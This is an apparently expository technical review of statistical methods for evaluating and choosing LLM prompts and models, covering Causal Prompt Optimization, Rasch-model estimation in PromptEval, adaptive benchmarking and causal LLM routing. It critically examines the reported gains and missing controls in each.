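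Statisticians also use this kind of subtraction in randomised trials, where there is no confounding to remove. In a trial of a blood-pressure drug, for example, they can subtract the pressure that each patient's history predicts, which leaves less unexplained variation and makes the estimated effect more precise. Dandl, Haslinger and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?*, simulated a trial in which each person had an even chance of treatment. With the same type of forest, subtracting the predicted outcome cut the mean squared error of the estimated effects by 32% to 42%, depending on the number of records and variables. In their simulations with confounding, the most important step was subtracting the propensity from the treatment. That step corresponds to e(x), which does nothing useful in a crossed test like the one on MATH.

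Causal Prompt Optimization probably gains less precision than this simulated trial does. Each patient in the trial receives only one treatment, so one group can contain sicker patients by chance. In a complete grid, difficulty cancels from the comparison without any adjustment, although some imbalance returns because a causal forest grows each tree on a random part of the records. Even so, subtracting m(x) probably helps mainly by focusing the model on differences between prompts.

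That benefit is not guaranteed. In a simulated randomised trial where every method used the lasso, a form of penalised linear regression, Nie and Wager found that the S-learner and the R-learner were among the best methods.

Chen and colleagues say that the two reward models share a machine-learning architecture, but the models also differ in that only the adjusted one assumes that a prompt's effect is a linear function of its coordinates. This assumption can itself improve the estimates when effects are small. Nie and Wager took data from a study of telephone calls to voters, added artificial effects of known size, and estimated them with the lasso and with boosted trees, using the same m and e for both. The lasso's mean squared error was 38% of that of boosted trees.

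A simple control would help to separate these explanations. One could subtract each query's average score across all the prompts from its individual scores in the grid, then train the ordinary predictor on the differences. This would remove the query's average difficulty exactly, much as RLPrompt's normalisation does, without a model of m or a causal forest. Chen and colleagues do not report such a control.

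### How well the two models ranked prompts

Chen and colleagues measured ranking with Kendall's tau-b, which compares prompts in pairs. A pair is concordant if the prompt with the higher prediction also got the higher score, and discordant if it got the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau-b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + P)(C + D + S)],

where P is the number of pairs tied only in the predictions and S the number tied only in the scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than a random order. They calculated tau-b separately for each query and averaged the results, so a model cannot score well by recognising easy queries.

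The adjusted model had the higher tau-b on all three benchmarks. The last two columns of the table convert these values to the share of success–failure pairs each model ordered correctly, assuming half the prompts succeed on each query.

| Benchmark | Tau-b, ordinary | Tau-b, adjusted | Pairs in order, ordinary | Pairs in order, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.0441 | 0.0608 | 53.1% | 54.3% |
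| VisEval | 0.0980 | 0.1283 | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| DABench | 0.1347 | 0.1509 | 59.5% | 60.7% |

Chen and colleagues describe the MATH result as a 38% improvement. This is correct for tau-b, but if half of the prompts succeed, it amounts to ordering about one more pair correctly out of every hundred pairs that contain one success and one failure. About half of all pairs are then of this kind, and a model that orders a share p of them correctly, and never gives two prompts the same prediction, has a tau-b of (2p − 1)/√2. If 90% of the prompts succeed, which may be nearer the truth for MATH, the ordinary model orders 55% of these pairs correctly and the adjusted model 57%.

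Low values are partly unavoidable because each pair of query and prompt had only one run. Suppose half of the prompts solve a query 60% of the time and the other half solve it 40% of the time. Even a model that predicted these probabilities exactly would order only 60% of the success–failure pairs correctly, counting ties as half. So a score of 54% may reflect a fair part of what anyone could learn from the MATH data. Running the grid a second time would show how well one set of results predicts another, and therefore how much room for improvement remains.

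Both models ranked prompts most accurately on DABench, where the prompts differ in substance as well as wording. Only some include the constraints on how to solve the question and a description of the data table. A reward model can learn that this information helps without detecting subtle differences between prompts.

Chen and colleagues give no error bars for tau-b. If they held out a tenth of the records, chance variation in individual runs gives each model's average on MATH a standard error of about 0.014, while the gap between the models is 0.017. On VisEval the standard error is about 0.018 and the gap is 0.030, and on DABench both are about 0.016. The error in the gap may be smaller, because the same chance variation affects both models. The adjusted model leads on all three benchmarks, which suggests a real improvement, but no single benchmark establishes one.

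### Whether the held-out queries were new

A reward model has to rank prompts on queries that were not in its training data. Chen and colleagues trained on 90% of the data and evaluated on the other 10%. They refer to unseen queries and prompts, but they do not say whether they held out whole queries, whole prompts or individual records. If they held out records at random, a typical MATH query would have about 181 results in the training data and 20 in the evaluation data. The model could then rank those 20 prompts by how well similar prompts had done on the same query, which it could not do for a new query.

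Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, show how much it can matter to account for groups in the data. They analysed simulated data on 10,391 pupils in 76 schools, based on a real experiment that encouraged pupils to believe that intelligence can grow. A causal forest fitted without accounting for schools appeared to show strong differences in the effect between pupils. The evidence for these differences almost disappeared when they tested such forests on schools left out of the training data, because the forest had fitted peculiarities of individual schools that did not carry over to others. A forest could fit peculiarities of individual queries in the same way, since a query can have up to 201 records.

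Both reward models would have benefited from a split by records, though not necessarily equally. The final accuracy tests avoid this problem because their queries do not appear in the training data.

Chen and colleagues also trained both models on smaller samples of the MATH data. With about 22,000 and 26,000 records, the adjusted model ranked prompts worse than the ordinary one. With about 29,000 or more, its tau-b was between 0.061 and 0.076, compared with 0.043 to 0.059 for the ordinary model. They attribute the change to the amount of data causal methods need to disentangle confounding. The grid had no confounding by difficulty, so a more likely explanation is that the forest must estimate 15 slopes for each query, which takes many records.

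Causal Prompt Optimization concludes that the adjusted model improves consistently as data accumulate, but the MATH figures do not support this. The model's tau-b on the full data, 0.0608, is at the bottom of the range for the larger samples, so it apparently ranked prompts better at some smaller size. Tau-b also varies by 0.015 between sample sizes, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two models.

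### Accuracy on new queries

In the final test, Causal Prompt Optimization chose a prompt for each new query, and Qwen2.5-14B answered the query. The strongest competing methods were optimisers that search for one prompt to use on the whole benchmark, including APE, OPRO and PromptBreeder. OPRO shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and instructs it to write better ones. PromptBreeder repeatedly changes prompts at random and keeps the more successful versions.

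| Benchmark | Test queries | Plain prompt | Best rival | Causal Prompt Optimization | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 300 | 88.33% | 89.33% (APE) | 90.00% | 1.7 points |
| VisEval | 400 | 50.25% | 53.25% (APE and OPRO) | 54.75% | 2.5 points |
| DABench | 90 | 54.00% | 62.33% (PromptBreeder) | 65.33% | 5.0 points |

The last column gives the approximate sampling error of the score for Causal Prompt Optimization.

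On MATH, Causal Prompt Optimization leads APE by two questions out of 300. Both methods answered the same questions, so the uncertainty in this gap depends on how often only one of them was right. If that happened on 30 questions, Causal Prompt Optimization was right on 16 and APE on 14, a split that chance could easily produce. Over the three benchmarks, the lead over the best rival totals about 11 of 790 queries. If only one method was right on 15% of queries, chance alone would give this total a standard deviation of about 11.

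The pattern across benchmarks is somewhat more favourable to Causal Prompt Optimization, which came first on all three. Comparing it with the best rival on each benchmark also puts it at a disadvantage. It beat the plain prompt by 5 questions on MATH, 18 on VisEval and about 10 on DABench, so it probably does improve on the plain prompt on VisEval and DABench.

The choice of settings may have inflated the VisEval result. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of the numbers of query and prompt coordinates on this benchmark. Overall scores ranged from 46.75% to 54.75%, and the highest is their main result. The next two scores were 53.50% and 53.25%, about level with APE and OPRO. They do not say whether they fixed the setting before they saw these scores.

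### Hard queries and the test of the reward model

According to Chen and colleagues, Causal Prompt Optimization's gains come mainly from hard queries. On MATH's hardest level, level 5, it tied with APE at 82%. The paper's conclusion omits this tie and gives the range for the strongest rivals as 77–80%. On the hardest level of VisEval, Causal Prompt Optimization scored 34%, behind APE at 36% and PromptBreeder at 35%.

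Only the DABench results fit the claim. Causal Prompt Optimization solved 50% of the hard questions there, compared with 42% for PromptAgent, the next-best method, and 28% for the plain prompt. DABench has 30 hard questions, so the lead over PromptAgent amounts to two or three questions, and each score has a standard error of about 9 points.

The most direct test of the causal claim keeps the search the same and replaces the adjusted reward model with the ordinary one. On level 5 of MATH, the replacement lowered accuracy from 82% to 80%, a difference of two questions out of 100. Chen and colleagues call the gap "attributable strictly" to the way the reward model selects prompts, but each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The language model also writes candidates and answers with some randomness, so two runs of the same method could easily differ by two points.

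A larger test could show whether one version is better. If the two versions disagree on 10% of questions, about 2,000 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. MATH, with 12,500 problems, is large enough for such a test.

Selecting prompts with a reward model seems to work better than picking candidates at random. Chen and colleagues report that random selection solved 44% of one group of DABench questions, compared with 57% for the plain prompt. They call these questions hard, but in their main results the plain prompt scored 57% on the medium questions, where Causal Prompt Optimization scored 69%. Rewritten DABench prompts can leave out the constraints or the description of the data, so a reward model could help considerably just by avoiding such prompts, without any causal adjustment.

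### Missing rivals and controls

The experiments do not compare Causal Prompt Optimization with Prompt-OIRL, QPO or TRPrompt, the methods that Chen and colleagues criticise for confounding. The six automated methods in the comparison each choose one prompt for the whole benchmark, so a lead over them could come from choosing a prompt for each query, even without a causal adjustment. Chen and colleagues object that existing query-level methods require costly fine-tuning of a language model. This is true of QPO and TRPrompt, but Prompt-OIRL trains only a boosted classifier and picks from a list of prompts.

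Another useful control would be the best fixed prompt in the training grid. The MATH grid contains the average score of each of the 201 prompts on the same 185 queries, so finding the best one takes no further runs. In the Prompt-OIRL experiments, the comparison with the best fixed prompt was the most informative.

The methods also had different budgets. The DABench grid took 26,240 runs, while Chen and colleagues estimate that a rival method needs 5,000 to 10,000 language-model calls for one optimisation. With an equal budget, the rivals could have tested more candidates or used more queries for each. Some rivals also performed suspiciously badly. DSPy scored 71.67% on MATH, almost 17 points below the plain prompt, and TextGrad returned the plain VisEval prompt unchanged.

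### A test with confounding built in

Chen and colleagues argue that Causal Prompt Optimization becomes cheaper over time because a company can retrain the reward model on its accumulated logs without paying for further runs. But such logs are where confounding is likely to arise, and a fully crossed grid says nothing about how well the method copes with it. The existing grids could provide the missing test without a single new run:

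1. Set aside some queries with their complete results, to measure ranking later.
2. For each remaining record, measure the query's difficulty by the share of the other prompts that failed on it. Leaving out the record's own result keeps its luck from influencing whether it stays in the data.
3. Delete records so that one group of prompts loses mainly easy queries and the other loses mainly hard ones. The groups should differ along a prompt coordinate, such as one related to length, so that the false association can carry over to new prompts.
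4. Make a control set of the same size by deleting records at random.
5. Train both reward models on both sets and compare their tau-b on the queries set aside in step 1.

This could reverse the ranking of the two prompts in the company's log. Suppose each has run on 100 easy and 100 hard queries, and we keep 60 of A's easy records and all its hard ones, but all of B's easy records and 60 of its hard ones. A then has 54 successes on easy queries and 50 on hard ones, or 65.0% of its 160 records. B has 85 and 24, or 68.1%. B now looks better, although A is better on both kinds of query.

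This keeps 80% of the records. For the whole MATH grid, that would be about 29,700 records, roughly the size at which the adjusted model began to have the advantage. Deleting many more would strengthen the confounding but could put the adjusted model at a disadvantage just from having too little data.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) varies the strength of confounding in its reward-model experiments through a parameter, ρ, where 0.5 means full randomisation. Repeating the thinned-grid test at several strengths in the same way would show whether the adjusted model's lead grows as the assignment becomes more uneven. If it does, the method is removing confounding that the ordinary model leaves in. If the lead stays the same, that would suggest it comes from the sharper focus on prompts or from the straight-line assumption.

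The ordinary model might also do well, since it receives the same query coordinates and can use them to account for difficulty. Another version of the test could hide the coordinates that best predict difficulty. Both models should then misrank prompts, because subtracting m(x) and e(x) can remove only the differences in difficulty that x describes.

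## PromptEval: separating prompts from queries when most tests were never run

The MATH grid for Causal Prompt Optimization took 37,185 runs. Running only a few percent of such a grid would save most of the computation, but each prompt would then be tested on a different set of queries, and its average score would again depend on how hard they were. When students take different exams, examiners often use item response models, which estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The same models can estimate the strength of a prompt and the difficulty of a query.

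### Strength and difficulty on one scale

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model. It gives prompt t a strength θₜ and query x a difficulty bₓ, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

P(correct) = σ(θₜ − bₓ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

A prompt of strength 1 has a σ(1) = 73% chance of answering correctly on a query of difficulty 0, and a σ(−1) = 27% chance on a query of difficulty 2. For a prompt of strength 0.5, the chances are 62% and 18%. The stronger prompt leads by 11 points on the first query and 9 on the second, but by only 1 point on a very easy query of difficulty −3.

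The gap in log-odds between two prompts is the same for every query. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They equal θₜ − bₓ, so bₓ cancels when both prompts run on the same query. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this cancellation to compare how well a language model answers the same question in two languages.

In the company's log, A beats B by 5 percentage points on easy queries and 10 on hard ones. In log-odds, the gaps are nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.41, so a single difference in prompt strength describes both quite well.

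### How shared queries link the prompts

Suppose someone has run prompt A on many medium and hard queries, and prompt B on many easy and medium ones. Queries within each group are equally difficult. The values in brackets are the model's predictions for tests that nobody ran.

| Queries | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | (89%) | 80% |
| Medium | 67% | 50% |
| Hard | 33% | (20%) |
| Average of the tests run | 50% | 65% |
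| Average with the gaps filled | 63% | 50% |

B leads by 15 points on the tests run. But on the medium queries, where both prompts were tested, A's odds of success are 2 to 1 and B's are 1 to 1, so A's odds are twice B's. If that ratio holds for the other queries, A's odds on easy queries should be 8 to 1, or 89%, because B's are 4 to 1. B's odds on hard queries should be 1 to 4, or 20%, because A's are 1 to 2. With these estimates included, A leads by 13 points.

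Without the medium queries, we could not make the correction, because we would know only that A solves 33% of hard queries and B solves 80% of easy ones. These figures exactly match two equally strong prompts if the odds of solving an easy query are 8 times those of solving a hard one. They also match exactly if A doubles the odds relative to B and the factor is 16, or if B doubles them relative to A and the factor is 4.

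If a log has only one result per query and each query has its own free difficulty, that difficulty can explain the result however strong or weak the prompt is. More records of this kind would not help separate the two. Either some queries must run under several prompts, or the analyst must predict difficulty from the query's text or a label. The company's log allows the second approach, because the analyst can use its "easy" label to assign all easy queries the same difficulty.

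*Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that the data determine all the strengths and difficulties in the Rasch model if, and only if, the tests that were run connect every prompt and query into a single network. Each test links one prompt to one query, so A and B need no query in common if each shares some with a third prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues use such indirect links to compare students who took different forms of a college admission test, and US senators who never served at the same time.

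Estimates from a connected grid can still be very imprecise. In the earlier example, prompts F and G shared 100 queries, but only the 10 on which their results differed affect the estimated gap in strength. F won 8 of these and G won 2, so the estimate is ln(8/2) = 1.39, with a standard error of 0.79.

Ordinary maximum likelihood, which fits a separate difficulty to each of the 100 queries, would estimate the gap at 2.77, exactly twice as large. More queries would not remove this bias, because each one adds another difficulty to estimate, but the bias shrinks as prompts are added. With few prompts, the analyst can use a conditional likelihood, which eliminates the difficulties before estimating the strengths and gives the 1.39.

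### How PromptEval chooses its tests and fills the gaps

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, used the Rasch model to estimate how a language model's score varies over a large pool of prompts. Their method, PromptEval, estimates the whole distribution of scores. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile is roughly what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile is what a user who knows little about prompting might get. The method has three steps:

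1. It picks a prompt with the fewest tests so far, pairs it with the least-tested query that this prompt has not yet met, and runs the test. Ties are broken at random. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so all prompts get about the same number of tests, and so do all queries.
2. It fits the strengths and difficulties to the results by maximum likelihood. This is a logistic regression, which takes a few seconds on a laptop.
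3. It keeps the real results and fills every gap with the predicted chance of success.

For J queries, the estimated score of prompt t is

Ŝ(t) = (1/J) { Σ (results of the tests run) + Σ (σ(θ̂ₜ − b̂ₓ) for the tests not run) }.

It is hard to estimate each prompt's strength separately when each has few tests. PromptEval can instead calculate a prompt's strength from its features, such as the number of line breaks and colons, or from an embedding shortened to 25 numbers. Prompts with similar features get similar strengths. Maia Polo and colleagues also tried using embeddings of the queries but saw no improvement, so they estimated each query's difficulty separately.

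PromptEval was tested on complete grids from three benchmarks, so its estimates could be compared with the true scores. The grids for MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, covered 100 prompts and 15 language models. The grids for BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and LMentry, a set of simple language tasks, had between 136 and 259 prompts. For each task, PromptEval received only 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 results. On MMLU, 200 results are 0.88% of an average subject's grid, slightly fewer than are needed to test one prompt on every question in the subject.

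Every version of PromptEval generally estimated the distribution much better than plain averages of the same results did. It estimated the median accurately from 200 results but usually needed more for the extremes. Across all of MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate percentiles for 100 prompts from as many results as it would take to test two. Errors were larger in subjects with many questions, and PromptEval's advantage over plain averages narrowed when they cut the pool to a fifth of its size.

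Plain averages were easy to beat at the smallest budget. On BBH, 200 tests give each prompt one or two results, so its average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The version with a separate strength for each prompt could not fully correct for difficulty with 200 tests either. That requires enough tests to link all the prompts and queries together, which is at least the number of prompts plus the number of queries, minus one. With 100 queries and at least 136 prompts, the minimum is at least 235 tests. An embedding replaces the separate strengths with about 25 weights, which may be why the versions with prompt features did best.

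In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PromptEval independently. They used it to estimate the score of the best prompt after DSPy had tuned prompts for eleven language models on mathematics questions.

| Share of the grid run | Average error |
|---|---|
| 5% | −8.2 to −8.8 points |
| 10% | −4.6 to −5.2 points |
| 20% | +1.5 to +1.9 points |
| 100% | +1.3 to +1.5 points |

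Most of these models scored below 35%, so an error of 8 points is large. PromptEval was designed to describe a pool of prompts, not to report the score of the best one, so the test is somewhat unfair to it. The error of about 1.4 points on the full grid, where there are no gaps to fill, comes from picking the highest score and from using a reference that averages over several good prompts. But the errors at 5% and 10% show that filled-in scores can be far too low when the grid is very sparse.

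PromptEval can also search for the best prompt in a fixed pool by dropping the weakest candidates in rounds. It chose prompts closer to the best in the pool than TRIPLE, an earlier search method, did. Small evaluation budgets remain risky, since *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that prompt rankings changed substantially between random seeds, particularly on small sets of queries.

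### Which missing tests do harm

Gaps in the grid don't have to be random. Chen, Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 test takers and 200 questions with half the answers missing. In one version, whole blocks of answers were missing in a fixed pattern, and in the other, the gaps were random. The mean squared error of the estimated log-odds was 0.067 with the blocks and 0.068 with the random gaps.

Choosing tests by query is also harmless, because the Rasch model accounts for difficulty. An evaluator can run more prompts on hard queries than on easy ones, or even give one prompt mostly hard queries, as the company's staff did. The grid must still be connected, and the model must fit the results well.

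Estimates become biased when someone chooses a test because they expect that particular prompt to do well on that particular query. Suppose prompt D solves 80% of geometry problems and 40% of algebra problems, and prompt E does the reverse. Both score 60% on an even mix. A tester who knows D is better at geometry runs it only on geometry, but runs E on everything. On geometry, D's odds of success are six times E's. Under the Rasch model, the same ratio applies to algebra. E's odds there are 4 to 1, so D's predicted odds are 24 to 1, or 96%. This makes D's estimated average 88%, 28 points too high. Running more tests chosen the same way would not reduce the error.

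Deleting results after seeing them does similar damage. QPO discarded records with low rewards, and a Rasch model fitted to the rest would treat the remaining successes as typical. Using recorded results to choose the next test is safer, provided all the results stay in the analysis. Maximum likelihood can then give sound estimates if the model is right, although the usual error bars may be wrong.

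### Whether all prompts find the same queries hard

The Rasch model assumes that a stronger prompt is stronger on every query, so it ranks the prompts in the same order for each query. Prompt C breaks this assumption because it does better than A on easy queries and worse on hard ones. The model can help a company choose one prompt for all its traffic, but it cannot match prompts to queries.

A common extension, the two-parameter model, multiplies θₜ − bₓ by a discrimination parameter aₓ, which is high for queries that sharply separate strong prompts from weak ones. A prompt's lead can then vary more freely, but the prompts still rank in the same order on every query.

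Several studies suggest that difficulty is fairly stable across prompts. In the coin-flip study, prompts, reordering and luck together explained only about 9% of the variance on HotpotQA. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) tested ten rewordings of each question. When a model had failed the original wording, usually only one of the ten succeeded. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies and concluded that the prompt, including its interaction with the choice of language model, accounts for little of the variance.

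Other results suggest that the ranking of prompts changes substantially from one subject to another. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues ranked the 100 prompts separately in each subject and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.45, depending on the language model, which is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.04 to 0.44 between the rankings of two subjects. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, since many prompts had similar scores. But the best prompt for law evidently need not be the best for chemistry, so it is safer to fit PromptEval's model to one subject at a time, as Maia Polo and colleagues did in their tests.

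Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found strong reordering between language models in the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH questions. Two versions of Mistral 7B differed by only 17 correct answers overall. On one task, however, the first led by about 30 points on questions whose correct answer was option A, and the second led by about 35 points on those whose correct answer was C. Questions grouped more strongly by correct answer when the scoring compared option letters than when it compared the full text of the options. Prompts often change how a model presents its answer, so they could plausibly cause similar reordering, though this study did not test that.

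Luo and colleagues represent such patterns by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between a model and a question from the log-odds of a correct answer, so a model does better on nearby questions. The same could be done with prompts, but estimating each prompt's position as well as its strength would take more tests.

A small complete grid can show whether this is worthwhile. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a design that runs every combination several times and splits the variance of the scores into components. One component measures how much the ranking of the scored texts changes from prompt to prompt. Repeated runs are essential because a single run per combination cannot distinguish real changes in ranking from random variation.

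### Choosing the most informative queries

Item response models can also tell an evaluator which queries to run. In the two-parameter model, the information that a query provides about strength is

I = aₓ² P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of success. This is largest at P = 50%. With the same discrimination, a query with a 95% chance of success provides about a fifth as much information.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this formula to test language models during training. The researchers estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the results of 102 other models. Their method then repeatedly chooses the question that is most informative at the current estimate of the model's ability. The table shows how far a model's estimated rank was from its rank on a second, related benchmark, and how much its score fluctuated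 between training checkpoints. Lower is better for both.

| Questions and scoring | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 500 | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, share correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, all three methods rank models about equally well, but choosing questions adaptively still halves the fluctuation. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, a method that stops each test once the ability estimate is precise enough. ATLAS needed between 30 and 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, it used 41 of 5,600 questions and estimated ability with an average error of 0.157, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3.

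Adaptive testing deliberately gives stronger models harder questions, which creates the same pattern that misled the company. The share of correct answers is then a poor measure of quality, and the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty estimates. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes choosing one informative subset of questions in advance and giving it to every model instead. Some models then get questions that reveal little about them, but no model gets an easier test. This approach seems safer for comparing a few dozen prompts.

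In 2024, Madaan and colleagues questioned whether item response models suit language models, writing of a "false promise" because methods built on them made scores fluctuate more between training runs. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed the problem for tinyBenchmarks, which uses a fixed set of 100 questions. Its fluctuation was 30.5, compared with 19.8 for random questions. They attribute the problem to the fixed set, and results from their own adaptive method support this explanation.

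Some of these models also fit the data badly. Li and colleagues calculated a standard measure of misfit, for which values up to 0.08 are acceptable. The values were between 0.04 and 0.07 for ATLAS, but between 364 and 647 for tinyBenchmarks. Values that large suggest that the calculation failed, probably because the method estimated up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models.

Estimated difficulties also go out of date. If none of the earlier models solved a question, the data cannot show how difficult it is, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates as models improve. *Prompt Stability Matters* (2025) points out that PromptEval does not measure whether a prompt gives consistent answers when the same query runs again.

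The company wants to know what share of its own queries a prompt would solve. Estimated ability can differ from this because the two-parameter model gives more weight to queries with high discrimination. PromptEval avoids the problem by converting strengths back into average scores. ATLAS can convert its estimates too, but it first removes questions whose results correlate weakly with the total score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a low correlation may reflect varied content rather than a faulty question. If an evaluator filtered queries this way before comparing prompts, the filter could remove the queries on which an otherwise weak prompt works best.

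## Choosing a model for each query from confounded logs

PromptEval can estimate missing results because the evaluator decides which tests to run. In a deployed service, users or a router choose the model for each query, often based on how difficult the query looks, and usually only one model answers. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) trains a router on such logs. The router chooses among models instead of prompts, but the statistical problem is the same as in the company's log.

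### Regret as the training objective

Models differ in price as well as accuracy, so Tsiourvas and colleagues define the utility of model t on query x as

y(x, t) = a(x, t) − λ c(x, t),

where a is the accuracy, c is the cost, and λ sets how much accuracy the user would give up to save money. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of similar queries at $0.0005 each, and a small one solves 70% at $0.0001. With λ = 100, their utilities are 0.75 and 0.69, so the strong model is the better choice. With λ = 500, they are 0.55 and 0.65, and the small one is better.

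The regret of a routing rule f is the average utility it loses by not picking the best model t* for each query:

Regret(f) = E[Y(t*) − Y(f(X))].

Most routers first predict each model's accuracy and cost, then pick the model with the highest predicted utility. Training those predictions to minimise squared error penalises every mistake, including those that don't change the choice. Regret is the utility lost by not picking the best model, so a mistake adds to it only if it changes the choice.

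The log shows the utility of only one model per query. Tsiourvas and colleagues estimate the rest by applying the doubly robust estimator to each query separately. For the model that answered query i, the estimate Ŷ(xᵢ, t) is the predicted utility plus the prediction's error divided by the propensity. For every other model, it is just the prediction. If the predictions and propensities are correct, an easy query in the company's log that A solved gets an estimate of 0.9 + 0.1/0.2 = 1.4 for A, and one that A failed gets 0.9 − 0.9/0.2 = −3.6. Neither is a possible score, but A solves nine easy queries for each one it fails, so the estimates average to the correct value of 0.9.

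### Two substitutes for regret

Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but a small adjustment usually doesn't change which models a router chooses. Regret then stays the same too, so it can't guide training. Tsiourvas and colleagues replace it with two smoother objectives.

The first, RM-Classification, labels each training query with the model that has the highest estimated utility, then trains a classifier to predict the labels. They prove that regret is at most a constant times the average distance between the router's choices and the labels. But the labels depend on luck, which can mislead the classifier. In the company's log, each easy query is labeled with the prompt that ran on it if that prompt succeeded, and with the other prompt if it failed. A gets the label on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% of easy queries, and B gets the other 70%. The classifier would therefore send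 easy queries to B, although A is better and both the predictions and the propensities are correct.

The second, RM-Softmax, has the network give each model a probability p(t | x) and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ { maxₜ Ŷ(xᵢ, t) − Σₜ p(t | xᵢ) Ŷ(xᵢ, t) }.

The first term doesn't depend on the router, so this amounts to maximising the estimated average utility. Extreme estimates such as 1.4 and −3.6 now average out over similar queries, and easy queries correctly go to A. This works only if the network cannot memorise individual training queries. Tsiourvas and colleagues stop training early, which helps prevent this.

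### Simulated logs

Tsiourvas and colleagues simulated their logs from two benchmarks that contain every model's result on every query, RouterBench with 11 models and SPROUT with 13. For each query, they drew one model at random, with probability proportional to e^a, where a is that model's accuracy on the query, and hid the other models' results. A model that answered correctly was therefore at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be logged as one that answered wrongly.

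This differs from the confounding in the company's log. Each model appears more often on queries that it gets right, but hard queries do not go to particular models, because each model is equally likely to be selected when all of them solve a query or none does. With this many models, the draw multiplies each model's odds of success in the log by roughly 2.7. A model that solves 50% of queries appears to solve about 73%, and one that solves 80% appears to solve about 92%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to about 18, which could lead a router to undervalue expensive models.

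The draw also violates the usual assumption that assignment is unrelated to the potential outcomes once the query's features are known. It depended on the outcomes themselves, which the features only partly predict, so the correction cannot remove all of the resulting bias.

### Where the gain came from

The table shows results on SPROUT with features from BERT, a small language model. The last column averages the published scores over eleven values of λ, from 0 to 1,000.

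| Router | Utility at λ = 0 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: separate predictions of accuracy and cost | 66.9 | 53.7 |
| One regression per model | 83.3 | 65.2 |
| Regression on the doubly robust estimates | 83.5 | 65.5 |
| RM-Classification | 84.2 | 66.0 |
| RM-Softmax | 85.0 | 67.4 |
| Classifier trained on every model's results | 86.0 | 68.9 |

RM-Softmax beats the baseline by 13.8 points on average, and 11.5 of those points come from switching to one regression per model. Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute this gain to correcting for past assignment. A regression on the query's features can adjust for confounding, but the baseline also predicts accuracy from the query. At λ = 0, cost is ignored and both methods predict the same quantity, yet they differ by 16.5 points. Some other difference in how they were fitted may explain much of this gap.

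Adding propensities, the step that most directly addresses how past queries were assigned to models, gained 0.3 points. Training on regret instead of squared error, with the same estimates, gained another 2.0 points. Neither gain was consistent on RouterBench. For example, with BERT features and λ = 1,000, one regression per model scored 50.2, the doubly robust regression 49.4 and RM-Softmax 47.6.

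A useful control would be to train every method on a log in which each model had the same chance of answering every query. If the baseline still trailed by 16 points, biased assignment could not explain the gap.

RM-Softmax may also have learned little about individual queries. At λ = 200 and λ = 300 on SPROUT, its scores varied by 0.00 across ten trials, each with a new random log and a newly trained network. That would be very unlikely unless it sent every query to the same model in every trial. The results omit the best single model as a baseline, so they cannot show whether choosing a model for each query helped.

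Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found a similar pattern in 21 routing methods trained with every outcome known. The five best methods differed by an average of 0.22 points in accuracy, but even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than choosing models with hindsight. They conclude that routers mainly learn which models are strong overall. On the one benchmark where they checked, luck in single answers explained little of the gap, since about 93% of it remained when they judged each model by the majority of ten answers.

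### Who assigns queries in real use

The confounding that the simulation left out is plausible in practice, because several companies describe routing queries by difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a router that sends harder problems to a slower reasoning model, based on the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Microsoft's *model-router* also routes partly by query complexity.

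These rules change over time. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free tier and cheaper Go plan to reasoning models. An analyst whose log spans that date needs separate propensities for each period. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that OpenAI's Dots assistants now choose a model for each task and can use several on one job, so a result may come from more than one model.

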